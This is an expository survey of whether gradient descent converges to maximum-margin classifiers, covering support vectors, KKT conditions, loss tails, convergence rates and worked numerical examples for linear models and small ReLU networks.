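# Does gradient descent find maximum-margin solutions in deep networks, and which training points matter if it does?

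## Margins, support vectors and the choice among perfect classifiers

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and training adjusts its parameters until it sorts a set of labelled examples well. Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings classify every example correctly but classify new inputs differently. Most of these settings would do badly on new data, yet the ones that training reaches tend to do well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys this puzzle. The best understood case is the linear classifier, where gradient descent, the standard training method, approaches the maximum-margin separator, and a few of the training points determine that separator. How much of this carries over to deep networks is an open question.

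### Linear classifiers and separable data

A linear classifier with weights w computes the weighted sum w·x of an input x's coordinates and predicts class +1 if the sum is positive and class −1 if it is negative. The inputs with w·x = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The margin of a training point x with label y is y(w·x), which is positive exactly when the classifier gets the point right. Training data are linearly separable if some w gives every point a positive margin.

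Since y(w·x) equals w·(yx), one can multiply every input by its label at the start and then drop the labels. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) do this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, and it shortens every formula below. With the labels absorbed into the inputs, w separates the data if w·xₙ > 0 for every n.

Suppose the folded points are x₁ = (0.5, 1.5), x₂ = (1.5, 0.5) and x₃ = (3, 3). It makes no difference whether x₂ was originally (1.5, 0.5) with the label +1 or (−1.5, −0.5) with the label −1. The weights (1, 0) separate these points, with margins 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The weights (0, 1) also separate them, as does every other direction in an arc of about 127 degrees. All of these directions make zero training errors, so the error count gives no reason to prefer one, but the choice still matters. In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) worked with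 feature spaces of up to about 10¹⁶ dimensions and warned that a hyperplane that separates the training data in such a space will not necessarily do well on new data.

### The hard-margin problem

One sensible choice is the separator that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, turned that idea into a tractable problem as follows. The distance from xₙ to the decision boundary is w·xₙ/‖w‖. Doubling w doubles the margins and leaves the distances alone, so the scale of w is free, and one can set it so that the smallest margin equals 1. The nearest point then lies at distance 1/‖w‖, and the largest distance goes with the smallest norm. This gives the hard-margin support vector machine:

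minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n.

The factor ½ does not change the solution. "Hard" means that no point may have a margin below 1. Cortes and Vapnik added a "soft" version that allows violations but penalizes them, for data that no hyperplane separates. Many classifiers also add a constant b to the output. Appending a coordinate of 1 to each input makes b part of the weight vector, but Soudry and colleagues point out that b² then counts towards the norm, so the solution differs from that of the usual support vector machine.

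To recognise the solution, attach to each training point a number αₙ, its multiplier, and form the Lagrangian ½‖w‖² − Σ αₙ(w·xₙ − 1). The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are then four requirements on w and the multipliers together:

- Stationarity: w = Σ αₙxₙ. This comes from setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to w to zero, and it makes the solution a weighted sum of training points.
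- Feasibility: w·xₙ ≥ 1 for every n, so w obeys the constraints of the original problem.
- Non-negative multipliers: αₙ ≥ 0. A point can enter the sum only with a positive weight, never a negative one.
- Complementary slackness: αₙ(w·xₙ − 1) = 0. For each point, either the margin is exactly 1 or the multiplier is zero, so points beyond the margin drop out of the sum.

The hard-margin problem is convex, meaning that its objective is bowl-shaped and its constraints cut out a region without dents. *KKT conditions* (Tibshirani, Mogali and Hu, 2016), a set of lecture notes, shows that the KKT conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for such a problem. Any w that meets them with some set of multipliers is therefore the optimum, which is unique here. The same notes describe the multiplier as an indicator of whether a point contributes to the decision boundary, and this interpretation is the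 basis for most of what people later hoped to find in neural networks.

For the three points above, the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5). The margins are 1, 1 and 3, so the constraints hold. The multipliers 0.25, 0.25 and 0 give 0.25·(0.5, 1.5) + 0.25·(1.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5), which is stationarity, and the only point beyond the margin has the multiplier zero. The points x₁ and x₂ are the support vectors, the training points that lie exactly on the margin. Deleting the points one at a time and solving again gives this:

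| Deleted point | New w | Distance to nearest remaining point | Margin of the deleted point under the new w |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.41 | – |
| x₃ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.41 | 3 |
| x₁ | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.58 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.58 | 0.6 |

Deleting x₃ leaves w unchanged. The multiplier of x₃ was zero, so the old w and the two remaining multipliers still satisfy the KKT conditions of the smaller problem, and because that problem is convex, w is still its solution. Deleting x₁ turns w by about 27 degrees. A training point's leave-one-out influence is the change in the trained model when that point is deleted and the model is retrained, so x₁ has a large influence on the weights and x₃ has none. Influence on the weights need not change the predictions, though. The classifier trained without x₁ still classifies x₁ correctly, with a margin of 0.6.

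A point on the margin does not always influence the separator. For example, if we add a fourth point, (1, 1), it has margin 1 under w = (0.5, 0.5), so it is a support vector. The old multipliers still give w if the new point's multiplier is zero, but so does a multiplier of 0.5 on the new point and zero on all the others. The unique separator therefore has more than one valid set of multipliers. With (1, 1) present, deleting x₁ leaves w unchanged. For this reason, some texts, such as SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, reserve the name "support vector" for points with a positive multiplier. Soudry and colleagues show that support vectors with a zero multiplier occur only in exceptional data sets, which have probability zero when the data are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. However, near-duplicates are common in real data and have almost the same effect, because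 either of two nearly identical points can stand in for the other.

### What the number of support vectors bounds

The deletion argument leads to a classical guarantee about new data. Delete one training point, retrain, check whether the new classifier gets the deleted point right, and repeat for every point in turn. The share of failures is the leave-one-out error. If the deleted point was not a support vector, the separator has not moved and the point is still on the correct side. Failures can therefore come only from support vectors, and

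leave-one-out error ≤ (number of support vectors) / (number of training points).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM* extends this result to test error. If all the points are independent draws from one distribution, then leaving one of n + 1 points out of training and testing on it is, on average, the same as training on n points and testing on a fresh one. The expected test error after training on n points is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors among n + 1 points, divided by n + 1. The lecture also proves a bound with D²/m² in place of the number of support vectors, where D is the diameter of a ball that contains the data and m is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. This bound is another reason to prefer a wide margin, however many points lie on it.

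The bound can be loose. In the three-point example it allows an error of two thirds, but the actual leave-one-out error is zero. It did rather better on real data. Cortes and Vapnik trained classifiers to tell each handwritten digit from the other nine, using 7,300 images from the US Postal Service and polynomial features of degree 1 to 7. The classifiers had between 127 and 200 support vectors on average. With those counts, the bound was at most 3%, and a single classifier's error on test images was at most 1.5%. Going from degree 3 to degree 7 multiplied the dimension of the feature space by about ten billion but raised the number of support vectors by only about 30%.

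The digit classifiers were observed to have few support vectors, but the theory does not guarantee that this is always so. Boser and colleagues note that the number of linearly independent support vectors cannot exceed either the dimension of the space or the number of training points. In the plane that limit is two, but when there are more dimensions than points, it allows every training point to be a support vector.

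Support vectors need not be good examples of their class. In a set of digits from real mail, Boser and colleagues found meaningless and ambiguous images among the support vectors with the largest multipliers, and removing such images lowered the test error. A classifier that maximises the smallest margin is by construction very sensitive to an odd point near the boundary, while one that minimises the average squared error mostly ignores it.

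### Losses without a minimum

Training a neural network minimises a loss rather than solving the hard-margin problem. The loss is a sum over the training points, L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xₙ), where ℓ shrinks as the margin grows. The logistic loss is ℓ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and the cross-entropy loss that most classification networks use extends it to many classes. The exponential loss is ℓ(u) = e⁻ᵘ. The logistic and exponential losses are nearly equal for large margins, and theorists call both exponential-tailed losses.

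Gradient descent starts from some w(0) and repeats the step w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Many theorems concern gradient flow because it is easier to analyse.

On separable data these losses have no minimiser at any finite w. Soudry and colleagues prove this by taking the inner product of the gradient, Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ)xₙ, with any separator w*, which gives Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ)(w*·xₙ). Every term is negative, because ℓ′ is negative (the loss always falls as the margin grows) and w*·xₙ is positive (w* separates the data). The sum is therefore negative, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the loss to zero, which requires every margin, and therefore the norm of w, to grow without bound.

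The predictions depend only on the direction w/‖w‖, and a low loss barely constrains that direction, because any separating direction can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if ‖w‖ is large enough. In the example, the weights (20, 0) have an exponential loss of about 0.00005, while the maximum-margin weights (0.5, 0.5) have a loss of 0.79. Yet the boundary for (20, 0) passes within 0.5 of x₁, compared with 1.41 for the maximum-margin boundary. The direction the weights approach therefore depends on the algorithm. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours them. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier with an exponential-tailed loss converges in direction to the hard-margin solution.

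However, the solution depends on just a few training points only in the limit. At any finite w, ℓ′ is non-zero at every training point, so x₃ moves the weights at every step along with x₁ and x₂, though less and less. In *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator*, Kowalczyk found that, for a broad family of relatives of the support vector machine, training points can drop out of the solution only if the loss is exactly zero over some range of outcomes. The logistic loss is not zero anywhere, though it lies outside that family.

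### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) gives as examples L-layer fully connected and convolutional networks with the ReLU activation max(0, z) and no bias terms.

For such a network, as for a linear classifier, scaling the weights leaves every predicted class unchanged. Lyu and Li therefore compare weights by the normalised margin, the smallest margin over the training set divided by the norm of the weights to the power L. The hard-margin problem is still to find the weights of smallest norm that give every training point a margin of at least 1, but the output is no longer linear in the weights, and the problem is no longer convex. The KKT conditions remain necessary for an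 optimum, but Vardi stresses that they are not sufficient even for a local one. Current theory establishes little beyond these conditions. *Watch Your Step*, a November 2026 paper on the optimizer Adam, summarises the result for general homogeneous networks under gradient descent: any direction that the weights approach is that of a KKT point of the margin problem.

Researchers have also applied the idea of support vectors to deep networks. *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2018) defines "network support vectors" as the training points with non-zero coefficients and uses their number to bound the error. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) says that the examples a network learns and later gets wrong during training resemble support vectors. Refael, Aides and colleagues at Google Research make the strongest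 claim in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025), which describes a method for choosing images for people to label. They write that a classifier, whether a support vector machine or a homogeneous network, "can be determined entirely by its margin (support) examples", and conclude that retraining without the other points yields the same classifier.

Their argument follows the one for x₃. A point beyond the margin has a zero multiplier, so the old weights still meet the KKT conditions after it is deleted. For a linear classifier, only one w can meet those conditions, so the solution stays the same. A deep network's margin problem may have many KKT points, and retraining on fewer examples might end at a different one. We therefore need to know whether training takes a deep network to its maximum-margin solution and, where it does, whether a few training points determine the result.

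## Why gradient descent on a linear classifier finds the maximum margin

Under an exponential-tailed loss, each training point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. On separable data all the margins keep growing, so after long training only the points with the smallest margins still contribute noticeably. This is the idea behind the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

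### The theorem

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Data: the training points are linearly separable.
- Shape of the loss: ℓ is positive and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Its slope changes at a rate of at most β and does not fade to zero for very negative margins.
- Tail of the loss: for large margins u, the slope −ℓ′(u) is close to e⁻ᵘ, with a relative error that itself shrinks exponentially. The logistic and exponential losses both satisfy this.
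- Step size: η is constant and smaller than 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs, a measure of how far the data stretch in any one direction.

The starting point can be anything, and the loss need not be convex. The slope of the exponential loss changes at an unbounded rate, but the result still holds for it if η is below 1/L(w(0)). After t steps the weights are then

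w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the solution of the hard-margin problem and ρ(t) is a residual. For almost all data sets the residual stays bounded, and for the rest it grows no faster than log log t. In both cases it becomes negligible next to log t, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ approaches ŵ/‖ŵ‖. The approach is very slow, because log t is.

### From growing margins to the KKT conditions

The gradient is not zero at any finite w. With a small enough step size, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared norms have a finite sum and the gradient approaches zero. Every margin must therefore grow without bound.

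For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is Σ e^(−w·xₙ) xₙ, so each step adds a small multiple of every training point to the weights. The coefficient e^(−w·xₙ) depends only on the point's current margin, w·xₙ. A point with a margin of 30 has a coefficient about two billionths as large as that of a point with a margin of 10.

Suppose the direction of the weights converges to a limit w∞. Each point's margin then grows in proportion to w∞·xₙ, so the gap between the smallest margin and any larger one grows without bound. The pull of points with larger margins becomes negligible relative to the pull of points with the smallest margin, so each step late in training is almost exactly a non-negative combination of the points with the smallest margin. The starting point and early steps contribute only a finite amount to weights that keep growing, so their share goes to zero. The limit w∞ must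 therefore also be a non-negative combination of those points.

Rescaling w∞ so that its smallest margin equals 1 gives a weighted sum of training points, as stationarity requires. Every margin is then at least 1, no coefficient is negative, and only points with a margin of exactly 1 have a positive coefficient. These are the four KKT conditions of the hard-margin problem. Because that problem is convex, only its solution ŵ satisfies them.

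The logarithmic growth of the weights follows from the same argument. If the weights are g(t)ŵ, then each support vector has margin g(t) and contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−g(t)), so g grows at a rate proportional to e^(−g). Solving for g gives log t plus a constant.

This argument assumed that the direction settles, which is part of what needs proof. Soudry and colleagues close the gap by guessing the answer and bounding the error. They write r(t) = w(t) − ŵ log t − w̃, where w̃ is a constant vector chosen to match the multipliers, and then ask how ‖r‖² changes over time. For the exponential loss under gradient flow, the change splits into two parts:

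- Each support vector contributes a term proportional to z(e⁻ᶻ − 1)/t, where z = xₙ·r is the amount by which its margin exceeds the prediction. The two factors z and e⁻ᶻ − 1 have opposite signs, so the term is never positive. If the margin has run ahead of the prediction, the point pulls less than predicted, and the error shrinks.
- The points beyond the margin contribute at most a constant times 1/t^θ, where θ is the smallest margin that any of them has under ŵ. Since θ is greater than 1, the total over all time is finite.

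The first part never increases the error and the second adds only a finite amount, so r stays bounded. The proof for finite steps and other exponential-tailed losses has more error terms but the same structure.

### The three-point example

The points x₁ = (0.5, 1.5), x₂ = (1.5, 0.5) and x₃ = (3, 3) have margins 1, 1 and 3 under ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). When the weights are close to ŵ log t, a point with margin m under ŵ has a current margin of about m log t and a pull of about 1/t^m. So the pulls of x₁ and x₂ fall as 1/t, and the pull of x₃ falls as 1/t³. The sum of 1/t over all steps diverges, but the sum of 1/t³ is about 1.2.

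With the exponential loss, gradient flow and a start at the origin, one can solve the example exactly. The two coordinates of w stay equal by symmetry, and the pulls develop as follows:

| Time t | Pull of x₁ (same for x₂) | Pull of x₃ | Total pull of x₁ so far | Total pull of x₃ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.000013 | 0.82 | 0.076 |
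| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.000000015 | 1.38 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.53 | 0.076 |

The weights at any time are the sum of the three points, each multiplied by its total pull so far. By t = 1, x₃ has made nearly all of its eventual contribution, while the contributions of x₁ and x₂ keep growing. As t grows, each point's total pull divided by log t approaches that point's multiplier in the hard-margin problem, which is 0.25 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃.

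In this run, the direction is right from the start because of the symmetry. If training starts at (2, 0) instead, x₁ has a margin of 1 and x₂ has a margin of 3, so x₁ gets about seven times as much weight in the gradient. Its margin therefore grows faster than that of x₂ until the two are almost equal. The same correction happens from any starting point, so the limit does not depend on where training starts.

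The difference between finite and infinite totals is clear in theory but can be hard to see in practice. For a point with a margin of 1.01 under ŵ, the sum of 1/t^1.01 is finite but comes to about 100. For a support vector, the sum of 1/t diverges, but takes about 10⁴³ steps to reach 100. Over any realistic length of training, a point just beyond the margin therefore affects the weights much like a support vector.

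### What fixes the residual

Soudry and colleagues also determine where the residual ends up when the support vectors span the data, meaning that every training point is a weighted sum of support vectors. For almost all such data sets, ρ(t) converges to a vector w̃ that satisfies

η e^(−w̃·xₙ) = αₙ for every support vector xₙ,

where αₙ is the multiplier of xₙ. The margin of a support vector at time t is therefore about log t + log(η/αₙ). Support vectors with larger multipliers lag behind the others by a constant amount, which stops mattering as log t grows. The multipliers and the step size fix w̃ except in directions at right angles to all the data, where training never moves the weights from their starting values.

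In the three-point example, x₁ and x₂ span the plane. In the exact solution, both coordinates of w equal ½ log(4t + c), where c tends to about 2.09. Without x₃, c is 1. The residual converges to (0.69, 0.69) in both cases, so x₃ does not affect even the residual's limit. The early gradient from x₃ raised the margins of x₁ and x₂, which made their own gradients smaller. The net effect is the same as starting training about a quarter of a time unit earlier.

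Points beyond the margin can permanently change the weights when the support vectors do not span the data. Take two points, p = (1, 0) and q = (2, 1). The hard-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives p a margin of 1 and q a margin of 2, so p is the only support vector. Since p can only move the weights along the first axis, any movement along the second has to come from q, whose total contribution is finite. Under gradient flow from the origin, the second coordinate converges to (log 4)/3 (about 0.46), whereas without q it would stay at zero. The first coordinate grows like log t, so the direction still converges to (1, 0). After a finite training time, a linear classifier keeps some of this tilt toward the second axis, and a network would too.

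### Which losses lead to the maximum margin

The proof requires the farther points' contribution to the gradient to become negligible compared with that of the nearest points. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines which losses have this property. Its counterexample uses a loss with a polynomial tail, ℓ(u) = 1/u for margins above 1, and the two points (1, 0) and (0, 2). The hard-margin solution is (1, 0.5), so the first weight should be twice the second. Under gradient flow, both weights grow like the cube root of t, and the ratio of the first to the second approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point ends up about 12% smaller than the maximum.

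Under the 1/u loss, a point with margin u pulls with strength 1/u², so a point with twice the margin of another pulls a quarter as hard, however large both margins become. With p and q, the weights converge to the direction (1, 0.15), about 9 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, and q keeps pulling about a fifth as hard as p. Deleting q and retraining from the origin would change the limiting classifier, although q is not a support vector. Whether only the nearest points matter therefore depends on the loss, even for linear classifiers.

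An exponential tail is sufficient for convergence to the maximum-margin direction, but not necessary. Nacson and colleagues write the slope of the loss as ℓ′(u) = −e^(−f(u)) and show that gradient descent converges to this direction if f grows faster than log u, some regularity conditions hold, and the weights and the gradients each converge in direction. This includes tails much heavier than exponential ones, such as e^(−√u), but excludes polynomial tails. Among the losses they analysed, those with exponential tails give the fastest convergence to the maximum margin when the step size is fixed.

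Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that, for any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, if the direction of the weights converges, the limit separates the data with a positive margin. For a loss that decays like u^(−b), however, that margin can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(b+1)) as the number of training points n grows, and they give a data set on which it does. With the 1/u loss, a hundred times more data could make the margin ten times smaller. For some losses whose tails are neither exponential nor polynomial, the direction may never converge.

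Gradient descent need not find the maximum-margin direction when the loss reaches its minimum at a finite w. The squared loss, (w·xₙ − 1)², penalises a point for having a margin above 1 as well as below it. For p and q, its minimum is at (1, −1), which gives both points a margin of exactly 1 but lies 45 degrees from the maximum-margin direction. When there are more dimensions than points, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. Gradient descent from the origin finds the one with the smallest norm, but from another starting point it may find a different one. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), with a penalty on the norm of w. Without the penalty, Nacson and colleagues note, gradient descent typically stops at a finite solution that depends on the starting point. The loss is flat once every margin exceeds 1, so gradient descent stops changing w.

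### Boosting and vanishing regularisation

Researchers studied the link between the exponential loss and margins in AdaBoost before applying it to gradient descent. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s, combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote. It can be described as coordinate descent on the exponential loss, because each round changes only the weight along which the loss falls fastest. Schapire and colleagues showed in 1997 that the resulting votes have positive margins. Later work, which Ji and colleagues review, proved that with suitably small steps AdaBoost maximizes the L1 margin, which is the smallest margin on any training point divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of their Euclidean (L2) length.

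The classifier with the largest L2 margin can differ from the one with the largest L1 margin, even with a single training point. For the point (1, 2), gradient descent from the origin moves along (1, 2), the direction with the largest L2 margin. Coordinate descent changes only the second weight, because the loss falls twice as fast along it, so it moves along (0, 1), the direction with the largest L1 margin. The data and the loss are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the algorithm.

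A second line of work added an explicit penalty on the weights. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) minimised L(w) + λ‖w‖² and let λ shrink to zero. They proved that the direction of the minimiser converges to the maximum-margin direction if, for any fixed fraction ε, ℓ(u(1 − ε))/ℓ(u) goes to infinity as u grows. The reason is similar to that for gradient descent. As λ shrinks, the norm B of the weights grows. When B is large, a unit direction v has a loss of roughly Σ e^(−B v·xₙ). The point with the smallest margin contributes nearly all of this sum, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. For any fixed λ above zero, the minimiser is generally not a maximum-margin solution. They also proved a version for other norms, in which an L1 penalty, for example, leads to the largest L1 margin.

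Their result concerned the minimisers of a penalised loss, whatever algorithm finds them. Ji and colleagues later connected it to gradient descent without a penalty. Let w̄(B) be the weights with the lowest loss among all those of Euclidean norm at most B. They show that while gradient descent stays within norm B, no step moves the weights farther from w̄(B). Suppose the weights converge to one direction while w̄(B) lies at an angle to it for arbitrarily large B. The weights would then pass their closest point to w̄(B) and move away from w̄(B) while still within norm B, which is impossible. So if gradient descent converges in direction, w̄(B) converges to the same direction. On separable data the converse also holds. This gives another way to prove the theorem of Soudry and colleagues for convex losses, because for exponential-tailed losses the direction of w̄(B) converges to the one with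 the largest L2 margin.

### Intercepts, ties, several classes and random batches

If the model gets its intercept b from a coordinate of 1 appended to each input, the theorem applies to the extended inputs, and the norm includes b². This can move the boundary a long way. For example, with one input at 5 labelled +1 and one at −2 labelled −1, the usual support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 1.5, and both points are support vectors. Gradient descent on the extended inputs approaches w = 0.4 and b = −0.2, which puts the boundary at 0.5, and only the point at −2 is a support vector. So the support vectors depend on how the programmer wrote the model, even when the data and the family of classifiers stay the same.

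In exceptional data sets, a support vector has a multiplier of zero in every valid set of multipliers. Replacing q = (2, 1) with (1, 1) produces such a case. The hard-margin solution is still (1, 0) and both points now have a margin of 1, but the solution is p alone, so (1, 1) has a multiplier of zero. The contribution of (1, 1) to the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/(t log t), so the second weight grows without bound but extremely slowly, like log log t. Soudry and colleagues handle such cases in general by setting aside the support vectors that can have positive multipliers, removing their directions from the remaining ones, and solving a new margin problem for what is left. The solution to this problem enters the weights multiplied by log log t, and they repeat the procedure if there are still zero multipliers. None of these extra terms changes the limiting direction.

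With K classes, the model has one weight vector per class and predicts the class whose weighted sum is largest. Soudry and colleagues prove that, for the cross-entropy loss and almost all separable data sets, the weights again grow like log t. Their direction converges to that of the solution that minimises the sum of the squared norms of the K weight vectors, subject to the correct class's weighted sum exceeding every other class's by at least 1 on every training point. Each point has K − 1 constraints instead of one, so an image of a 4 may be on the margin against the class 9 and far beyond it against the class 0.

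Training usually computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that with a fixed learning rate this method converges to the same L2 maximum-margin direction for almost all separable data sets. On separable data, the gradient of every example goes to zero, so the noise from random batches disappears without the shrinking learning rate that is normally needed. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, made no qualitative difference, but Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, converged to a different direction.

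### Data that no hyperplane separates

Real data often contain conflicts, such as two identical inputs with opposite labels. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) worked out how gradient descent started from zero behaves on arbitrary data with the logistic or exponential loss. They divide the training points into two groups. A point is in the separable group if some weight vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other training point a negative one. In the remaining group, any weight vector that gives one point a positive margin must give another a negative margin.

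The loss on the remaining, conflicting points has a finite minimizer v̄, and the weights converge to it within the space that these points span. In the orthogonal complement of that space, the weights grow without bound along ū, the direction in the complement with the largest margin on the separable group. For fully separable data, v̄ is zero and ū is the usual maximum-margin direction.

For example, suppose the folded data contain the point (0, 1) twice, the point (0, −1) once and the point (1, 1) once. The copies of (0, 1) conflict with (0, −1), and under the logistic loss the second weight converges to log 2, about 0.69, which matches the two-to-one majority. The first weight grows without bound, so the direction converges to (1, 0). If (1, 1) were the only training point, the direction would converge to (1, 1). The conflicting points therefore turn the separator by 45 degrees, even though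 they are not support vectors in any ordinary sense, because they determine the directions in which the weights can keep growing.

If every point belongs to the conflicting group, the weights do not grow without bound and there is no margin to maximise. A single wrong label can cause this. If the three-point example also includes the input (1, 1) with the wrong label, which becomes (−1, −1) after folding, no direction gives any point a positive margin without giving another a negative one. The logistic loss then has its minimum at about (0.48, 0.48). Deleting x₃ moves the minimum to about (0.35, 0.35). By symmetry the boundary stays where it was, but the predicted probabilities change, and with less symmetric data the boundary would usually move too. At a finite optimum, every training point influences the weights, including those the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

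## How slowly the margin grows and what finite training reaches

After t steps, the weights of a linear classifier are ŵ log t plus a residual that is usually bounded. A support vector then has a margin of about log t and a loss of about e^(−log t), so the total loss falls like 1/t. The error in the direction is roughly the part of the residual perpendicular to ŵ divided by the length of the weights, so it falls only like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues prove these rates and show that the shortfall in the margin also shrinks like 1/log t. They also construct an example in which convergence is no faster.

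The natural logarithm of a thousand is 6.9, and that of a million is 13.8. Halving the error in the direction therefore means squaring the number of steps. In the example with p = (1, 0) and q = (2, 1), where the second weight settles at about 0.46 under gradient flow while the first keeps growing, the effect looks like this:

| Time t | Training loss | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|
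| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.8° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.9° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.0° |

Between the first row and the last, the loss falls by a factor of a billion and the angle by a factor of four.

Changing the loss or adding linear layers does little to speed up convergence. Nacson and colleagues show that 1/log t is the best rate a fixed step size can achieve for the broad family of losses they analysed. They find the same rate for linear networks of any depth, assuming that the loss goes to zero, the directions converge and the support vectors span the data.

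### Why validation loss can rise while validation error falls

The maximum-margin separator usually misclassifies some new points, and the loss on those points grows with the weights. Suppose ŵ gives a validation point a margin of −0.5. Its logistic loss after t steps is then about log(1 + t^0.5), which is 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million. The losses on correctly classified points go to zero, so a single misclassified point eventually makes the validation loss grow like log t. The direction can still improve and the share of misclassified points can still fall while this happens.

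As an early illustration, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with momentum, a constant learning rate and no regularisation:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
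| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by more than a quarter. The norm grew roughly logarithmically, by 0.7 to 3.1 each time the number of epochs doubled. However, the theorem describes training only after the network has fitted all the training data, and most of the fall in validation error came before that point. From epoch 400 to epoch 4,000, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The experiment did not measure the margin, and the theorem does not cover networks in which every layer is trained. The table fits the predictions about norm and loss, but it is weak evidence that a growing margin lowered the error.

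### The same rate in a small ReLU network

In a nonlinear network, the boundary could in principle move faster than the weights grow, because the bias terms can shift it. A proof that the weights grow like log t therefore does not settle how fast the margin improves. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, settled the matter for a very small network. It takes a single number x and has two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights:

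f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

The training set has two points, −1 labeled −1 and +1 labeled +1, and the loss is exponential. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Once the average loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which puts the boundary at 0. Gradient descent with a small fixed step converges to the same direction.

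Smorodinsky and colleagues derive the rate by following the individual parameters. After some time, the neuron with weight w₁ responds only to the point +1, and the neuron with weight w₂ only to −1. From then on, each step adds equal amounts to w₁ and b₁, and it subtracts from w₂ exactly what it adds to b₂. The quantities w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ therefore stop changing. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

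The denominator grows like log t. The numerator depends on how the two neurons balance. The neuron with the weaker output on its point takes larger steps until w₁ + b₁ and b₂ − w₂ are nearly equal. Together with the two fixed quantities, this equality makes b₂ − b₁ converge to half of (w₁ − b₁) + (w₂ + b₂), a constant that is zero only for exceptional starting weights. The distance from the boundary to its best position is thus a constant divided by something that grows like log t. For almost every start with a loss below 0.5, and any fixed step size up to 0.5, the margin converges at a rate of exactly order 1/log t. The biases do not speed this up, because each grows in step with its own neuron's weight and the difference between them approaches a constant.

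Suppose training starts from w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and zero biases, with a step size of 0.3. The boundary is initially at 0. The second neuron has the weaker output, so b₂ grows faster than b₁ and pushes the boundary towards +1. By the update rules above, the boundary reaches about 0.2 within a hundred steps, then moves slowly back. It is at about 0.09 after a million steps and about 0.05 after a trillion. For starting weights in this region, Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a looser bound. At every step t from 7/η on, x* is at least 1/(25 + 5 log(1 + 4ηt)), which is about 0.01 after a million steps.

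They then ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation and a step size of 0.05. The network learned to classify both points in 2,368 of them, which required w₁ to start positive and w₂ negative. All the successful runs reached the balanced state, most within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of them, b₂ − b₁ converged to a value of magnitude at least 1. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position needs a denominator of about 100, which takes on the order of 10⁴³ steps. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better, because the same dynamics can arise in part of the network. That is plausible, but their theorem covers only the two-neuron case.

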